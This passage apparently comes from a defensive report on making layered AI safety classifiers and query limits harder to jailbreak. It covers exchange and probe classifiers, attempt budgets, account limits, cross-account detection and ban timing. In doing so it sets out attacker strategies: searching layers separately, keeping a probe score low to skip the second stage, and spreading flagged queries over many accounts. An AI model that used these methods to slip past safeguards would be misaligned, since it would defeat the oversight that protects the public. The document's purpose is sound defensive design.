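The nearest equivalent in AI pipelines is a classifier that judges the request and the answer together. Anthropic's earlier safeguard, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the request and another that read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this pair was vulnerable because some harmful answers looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request.

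The *exchange classifier*, which replaced both older classifiers in the first version tested, reads the request and then reads the answer together with the request, in short batches as the model writes it. If an attacker changes the request, the classifier reads the answer in a new context, so a disguise that worked for the answer may stop working.

The main classifier used about 50 per cent more computing than the older pair, because a larger model now had to read every answer. Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which used less computing and passed on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the front stage is a probe that reads the main model's internal activity and needs hardly any computing. It sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage.

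Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a single method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | High-risk methods found | Test queries | Real requests refused |
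|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last column covers all refusals in ordinary use, including justified ones, so the false refusal rate is lower. For comparison, the system published in 2025 refused 0.38 per cent of real requests.

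Testers found high-risk methods about half as often against the exchange classifier as against the older pair. That is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally hard to defeat, two or fewer of the 15 finds would be against the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The times also suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to defeat. Four methods that worked on all eight questions against the older pair took an average of 27 hours each, while the only one found against the exchange classifier took 100.

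The later systems are harder to compare, because Anthropic also changed the underlying models, the rewards and half of the questions. One find in 198,000 queries isn't clearly better than five in 569,000. No paid tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against either of the two-stage systems, but experts outside the paid programme found one against the earlier system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

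These results also do not show how much of the gain came from lower retention. A better classifier could have produced the gain too, and the tests did not measure whether solved parts kept working.

The two-stage arrangement also changes how the layers' costs combine. If the probe's score stays below the threshold, the exchange never reaches the second stage, so an attacker who can reliably keep that score low has only the main model left to solve. The cost of getting past the two stages is then neither a product nor a sum, and may be as low as the cost of the probe alone. A designer who uses this arrangement to save computing should set the threshold low enough that harmful exchanges nearly always reach the second stage.

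### When coupling makes the layers alike

If a designer keeps the input classifier and replaces only the output classifier with one that reads both the request and the response, both layers see the request, and the same wording may fool them both. Cunningham and colleagues found that their input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier without any special training. A pipeline that used it in both positions would have two layers with nearly the same weaknesses. Their design avoids this by dropping the separate input classifier.

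The two effects change the number of attempts in opposite directions. Let c be the chance that an attempt passes the second layer given that it has passed the first, and let r be the retention. Finding a way past the first layer takes 100 attempts on average, and the second stage of a separate search then takes 1/(c × r) attempts.

| Second layer | c | r | Separate search | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
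| Reads only the answer | 1/100 | 1 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Reads both texts, unrelated weaknesses | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| Reads both texts, some shared weaknesses | 1/10 | 1/10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Reads both texts, many shared weaknesses | 1/2 | 1/10 | 120 | 200 |

In the second row, coupling makes a separate search more than five times as long. In the third, retention falls tenfold and c rises tenfold, so coupling leaves the length of a separate search unchanged and makes a joint search ten times easier. With many shared weaknesses, both searches are shorter than before. Coupling lengthens a separate search only if retention falls by a larger factor than c rises.

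Shared weaknesses may also keep retention high, since a change that works against one classifier will tend to work against a similar one. An assessor must therefore measure both c and r on the assembled pipeline. The usual test for dependence gives c by sending the same attempts through both layers. To estimate r, the assessor takes parts that already get past the input classifier, adds the parts aimed at the second layer, and counts how often the input classifier still lets the result through.

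A designer can limit the rise in c by giving the second layer different evidence from the first. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the separate classifier's stopped more attacks than using either score alone or averaging the two separate classifiers' scores. The exchanges were a fixed collection, so the result is evidence about c but does not measure r.

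## Limiting the number of attempts

A query budget limits how many attempts an attacker can make without changing how many the attacker needs, so its value depends on the number needed. Almost every search fails if the budget is far below the sum of the attempts needed to defeat each layer, and almost every search succeeds if it is far above their product. Between the sum and the product, the outcome depends on whether the attacker can search the layers separately.

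### One pipeline, three kinds of search

The figures in this example are invented, and the arithmetic is original. Three independent layers let through 1 attempt in 50, 1 in 200 and 1 in 20. The provider closes each account after 100 attempts, so an attacker with 20 accounts gets 2,000 attempts. A part of the attack that works on one account also works on the others, and adding a part never stops earlier ones from working.

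| What outsiders can tell apart | Average attempts needed | Success with 1 account | Success with 20 accounts | Accounts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 270 | 18% | 99.99% | 3 |
| Only the third layer from the first two | 10,020 | 0.8% | 18% | 70 |
| None of the layers | 200,000 | 0.05% | 1% | about 1,390 |

In the last row, the chance of success with 20 accounts is 1 − (1 − 1/200,000)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent. In the middle row, the attacker needs about 20 attempts for the third layer and can use the rest on the first two, which both let the same attempt through once in 10,000 times. In the first row, the attacker runs out of attempts about 7 times in 100,000.

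The attacker has the same budget in every row. Multiplying the bypass probabilities gives a 1 per cent risk even for the pipeline in the first row, which this attacker defeats almost every time. To keep a separate search's chance of success to 1 per cent, the provider could allow only about 28 attempts in total, or one or two per account.

Giving each account its own version of the layers would hardly stop this attacker. Even if a solution found on one account never worked on another, the attacker would succeed on at least one of the 20 accounts 98 per cent of the time.

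The period the limit covers also matters. If each account's 100 attempts renew every month, the same 20 accounts get 24,000 attempts in a year. The chance of success then rises from 18 to 91 per cent when the first two layers look alike, and from 1 to 11 per cent when all three do.

### Login limits as a precedent

The current American rules for logging in to government services are in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). Its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows at most 100 consecutive failures with one authenticator, such as a password or a device that produces codes, on one account. The system must then disable that authenticator until the user registers it again. The rule is stricter for fingerprint and face checks. After five failures, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each further try, up to a total of 50. If the system can detect fakes, these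 limits rise to ten and 100.

NIST explains the figure of 100 as a balance between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of restoring locked accounts. A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, so in a joint search, 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If a login showed when the first three digits of a fixed code were right, the chance would rise to about 1 in 200. A limit chosen for a joint search can therefore be much too generous when an attacker can search for each part separately.

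Two features of login limits do not apply to AI pipelines. A login limit protects the account the intruder is trying to enter, whereas an attacker on an AI pipeline owns the accounts and can open more. Failed guesses at one person's password also reveal nothing about anyone else's, but an attacker on an AI pipeline learns from each account about layers that all customers share.

The other difference is that a login system can reset its count of failures after a success. NIST advises this because a correct password is good evidence that the user is genuine. A harmless question that passes every layer is not good evidence that the user has no harmful intent. If it reset the count, an attacker could stay under a limit of 100 by asking one after every 99 blocked attempts. The provider therefore has to count blocked attempts over a long period, regardless of any successful requests in between.

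One of the NIST rules does suit a pipeline. When a login system sends a new one-time code to the user's phone, failures against the old code still count toward the limit. A provider that replaces a classifier should likewise keep each account's existing count of failures.

### Counting all attempts or only blocked ones

Few services could close accounts after 100 requests of any kind, since many customers send that many in a day. A provider can set a much lower limit if it counts only blocked requests. In the worked example, the two ways of counting give almost the same result, because every attempt except the last is blocked. Real attackers, however, may be able to learn from requests that no layer blocks, which a limit on blocked requests would not count.

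In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) studied attacks that query a classifier repeatedly. Researchers had usually measured such attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that flagged queries are worse for an attacker than others, because they can lead to throttling or suspension. They found that existing attacks produced a great many flagged queries. Their own versions of these attacks produced 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer, but some needed moderately more queries in total and others significantly more.

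Nobody has shown that the same savings are possible on a pipeline of language models. If they were, the 2,000 blocked attempts in the example would be as effective as 3,000 to 14,600 attempts without the savings. The chance of success would rise from 1 per cent to between 1.5 and 7 per cent when no layer stands out, and from 18 per cent to between 26 and 77 per cent when only the third layer stands out.

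*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evading classifiers, objects that the stealthier attacks still produce a few hundred flagged queries, which is plenty to alert a defender. This objection is reasonable if all the flags come from one account and someone is watching. But an attacker who spreads 300 flagged queries evenly over 20 accounts produces only 15 flags per account.

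An attacker can trade blocked queries against ordinary ones to lower the total cost. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, designed attacks on image classifiers that minimise total cost when some queries cost more than others. A provider can estimate the trade-off its own rules create. Suppose a new account costs $5 and closes after ten blocks, so each block costs the attacker 50 cents. If an ordinary request costs 1 cent, the attacker saves money by replacing one blocked request with up to 49 ordinary ones. A second, looser cap on all requests, set well above what most customers send, limits how many blocked requests an attacker can replace this way.

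### Whose attempts to add together

Accounts are easy to count, but an attacker can easily replace them. If each account costs $20, the attacker in the worked example pays $60 for an even chance of success when all the layers are distinguishable, $1,400 when the first two look alike, and about $27,800 when all three do. If accounts are free, the attacker only has to go to the trouble of registering them.

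The provider can instead limit the total number of attempts across all accounts that share a payment method. If the attacker's 20 accounts use four cards and the provider allows 100 attempts per card, the attacker has 400 attempts instead of 2,000. Searching each layer separately still succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but the chance falls to 4 per cent if the first two layers look alike and to 0.2 per cent if all three do. With a limit for each verified person, the table's figures for one account would apply to a lone attacker.

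Shared cards and devices make these limits unfair to some customers. A company may pay for hundreds of employees with one card, and one careless employee could use up everyone's allowance. NIST advises public services to let several people register the same phone, because families share phones, but allows a cap on accounts per phone to prevent large-scale fraud. A provider could likewise let several accounts share a card and investigate only when the number is unusually high.

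Checking identities makes accounts much harder to replace, though an attacker may use stolen documents or recruit other people. It also excludes customers without suitable documents and requires the provider to protect the personal data it collects. A provider could check only customers who want access to its most dangerous capabilities or a higher limit.

### Looking for related attempts across accounts

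In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that UK AISI's automated searches against two companies' classifiers took about 660,000 and 800,000 queries. The searches raised many flags, but the accounts were exempt from bans. They recommended monitoring across queries as well as within each one. With a limit of 100 attempts per account, a search of 660,000 queries would need 6,600 accounts.

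A provider may be able to link attempts from different accounts by their similarity. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a detector for image classifiers that records past queries and raises an alarm when new ones resemble them too closely. Later designs stored compact fingerprints of the queries so that they could compare queries across all accounts. In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues showed that attacks adapted to such detectors could evade several of them. Detection is also easier for images than for text, because an attacker on an image classifier usually makes small changes to one picture, whereas an attacker using text can word the same request in entirely different ways.

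A separate search is easier to detect than a joint one, in which each attempt can be completely new. In a separate search, the attacker keeps the part that solved the first layer, so about 220 of the 270 attempts in the worked example contain the same text or something close to it. Suppose the provider notices this text after it has appeared in 20 blocked attempts across all accounts, then blocks it everywhere. The attacker has to solve the other two layers within those 20 attempts or start again with the first. The average search rises from 270 attempts to about 2,000, which is the whole allowance of the 20 accounts. An attacker could disguise the solved part by rewording it each time, but some rewordings would no longer work, so retention would fall.

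False matches limit how many requests a provider can usefully compare. A service with 1,000,000 requests a day has about 500 billion pairs to compare, and if one unrelated pair in a billion looks alike, it gets about 500 false matches a day. If it compares only the 10,000 requests that a layer blocks each day, it has about 50 million pairs and gets about one false match every 20 days.

Honest requests are less varied than this calculation assumes. Thirty students may paste in the same assignment, and a company's software may put the same instructions at the start of every request. The provider should therefore review a match before closing any account. Comparing requests also requires keeping some record of them, which customers with confidential work may not accept.

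### Closing accounts at once or later

If an account closes the moment it reaches the limit, the attacker learns which attempt caused the ban. Someone with several accounts can then work out the limit and which refusals count towards it.

Operators of some online games delay bans for this reason. They detect cheating software, wait, and then ban many players together, so that the software's developers cannot easily tell how it was detected. A delay is riskier for an AI pipeline, because nobody can take back a dangerous answer, while a cheater who plays for another week spoils some games. An attacker who sends 1,000 attempts a day makes 7,000 more during a one-week delay. In the worked example, one account would then almost certainly complete a separate search, but would have only about a 3.5 per cent chance of completing a joint search.

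The provider can avoid most of this risk by applying the limit immediately and announcing it later. Once an account reaches the limit, the pipeline refuses all its requests in the sensitive area, and the provider closes the account some days afterwards. Until then, the attacker learns nothing about the layers from further attempts, because they all fail regardless of content. But the attacker can discover the restriction by resending a request that used to pass.

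A secret restriction is also hard on honest users, who would keep rewording a harmless question that the pipeline will never answer. It may also violate the European duty to give reasons, if that duty applies to the service. It is fairer to count blocks from all layers equally and tell users promptly when their account has reached its limit. The ban then reveals the limit to an attacker, but not which layer fired.

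### How quickly success rises with repeated attempts

To choose a limit, a provider needs to know how much each extra attempt helps an attacker. Some of the best public figures concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or other material that an AI agent reads. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results for an adaptive attacker, which refines its attacks between attempts, after one attempt and after 200. The security company Gray Swan also tested the model with a fixed collection of attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results for one, ten and 100 attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has newer figures of both kinds.

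| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding, adaptive, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, adaptive, standard thinking | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.5, fixed collection | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, fixed collection | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding, adaptive, with thinking | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
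| Opus 5, fixed collection | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The fourth column is this report's own calculation, using the formula for repeated attempts. Measured success is lower than calculated in every row. This may seem odd for the adaptive attackers, since learning from failures should improve their later attempts.

The most likely explanation is that test scenarios, like harmful requests, differ in difficulty. Suppose that each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success in a tenth of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.3 per cent, and within 200 attempts the attacker defeats almost exactly a tenth of the scenarios, which matches the figures in the first row. The attacker may well have learned something too, but we cannot tell from averages over all scenarios.

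An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to setting the limit. In a test of web browsing without additional safeguards, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios and succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in only 11. About 4 in 10 attempts succeeded in those 11 scenarios, so even a limit of three attempts would have protected few of them. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards turned on, no attack succeeded in any scenario, which no limit on attempts could have achieved.

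Published figures can also be misread. Anthropic reports a success rate of 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 in a browser test where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts at each environment. This is the share of individual attacks that worked, so the attacker may have defeated nearly every environment once or twice, or a few of them many times. A provider choosing a limit needs to know how many attempts it took to get the first success in each environment.

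### The cost to heavy legitimate users

Honest customers also receive refusals, and the heaviest users receive the most. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, on the company's own chat service, the model refused 0.34 per cent of harmless requests involving sensitive subjects. Anthropic measured this without its additional safeguards, so customers may see more refusals.

At that rate, someone who asks 300 such questions a month gets one refusal on average and has less than one chance in a million of reaching a limit of ten blocks. A toxicologist or security researcher who asks 3,000 gets about ten refusals on average and has a 57 per cent chance of reaching the limit. These chances hold only if refusals fall at random, but someone whose ordinary vocabulary triggers a classifier once will probably trigger it again soon.

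The problem is worse for large customers. If a company's software sends 1,000,000 requests a month and 0.05 per cent are refused, the company gets 500 refusals a month. It would reach a limit of 100 within a week, and all its users would lose the service at once. Some of the refusals may be caused by the company's own customers, and the provider may not be able to tell those customers apart unless the company passes on a separate label for each one.

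A provider can limit blocked requests by their share of a user's total instead of by their number. An attacker can then stay within the limit by adding harmless requests. If the limit is 1 per cent, the attacker needs 99 harmless requests for every blocked one. At 1 cent each, these would add about $270 to the cost of the separate search in the worked example and about $200,000 to the cost of the joint one. This limit therefore raises the attacker's cost without capping the number of attempts, and whether the added cost deters anyone depends on whether the search is joint.

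A provider can reduce the harm to honest specialists by giving verified customers higher limits, as long as it watches those accounts closely, and by offering a quick appeal to a person who can read the blocked requests. A biologist's blocked requests are usually about the biologist's own work, whereas an attacker's are often dozens of versions of one question. A reviewer can see this difference before it shows up in a count of blocked requests.

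### Attempts that a budget does not reach

According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that gets past them. The proof does not show how to find that prompt. Vassilev wants defenders to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. A limit on attempts can add to that cost only for attempts that the provider sees and attributes to the right person.

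Counting blocked requests per account misses any work the attacker does on copies of the layers outside the service. It also attributes prompt injection to the wrong person, because the request containing the hidden instruction comes from the victim's account. If an injection succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time and 1,000 people's agents read the page that contains it, the attacker can expect to hijack two of them, even though no account has made more than one attempt. Counting the blocks against those accounts would punish the victims. The provider could instead count the blocks against the website or sender that supplied the text.

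A limit on blocked requests also misses requests that no layer blocks. A contractor spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks from more than 6,500 requests. Anthropic found that one was permitted work and that the other ten used requests that its policy allows individually. Six of those ten produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model. Requests that stated the real aim were blocked, but the permitted ones would not have counted toward such a limit.

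An attacker who copies someone else's finished bypass doesn't need to search for one, but a low limit can still matter if the bypass is unreliable. McKenzie and colleagues' combined attack succeeded on about 3 per cent of tries, by the rough estimate given earlier. An attacker whose account closes after ten blocked tries would have about a 27 per cent chance of getting an answer to one question, compared with 71 per cent in the full 40 tries.
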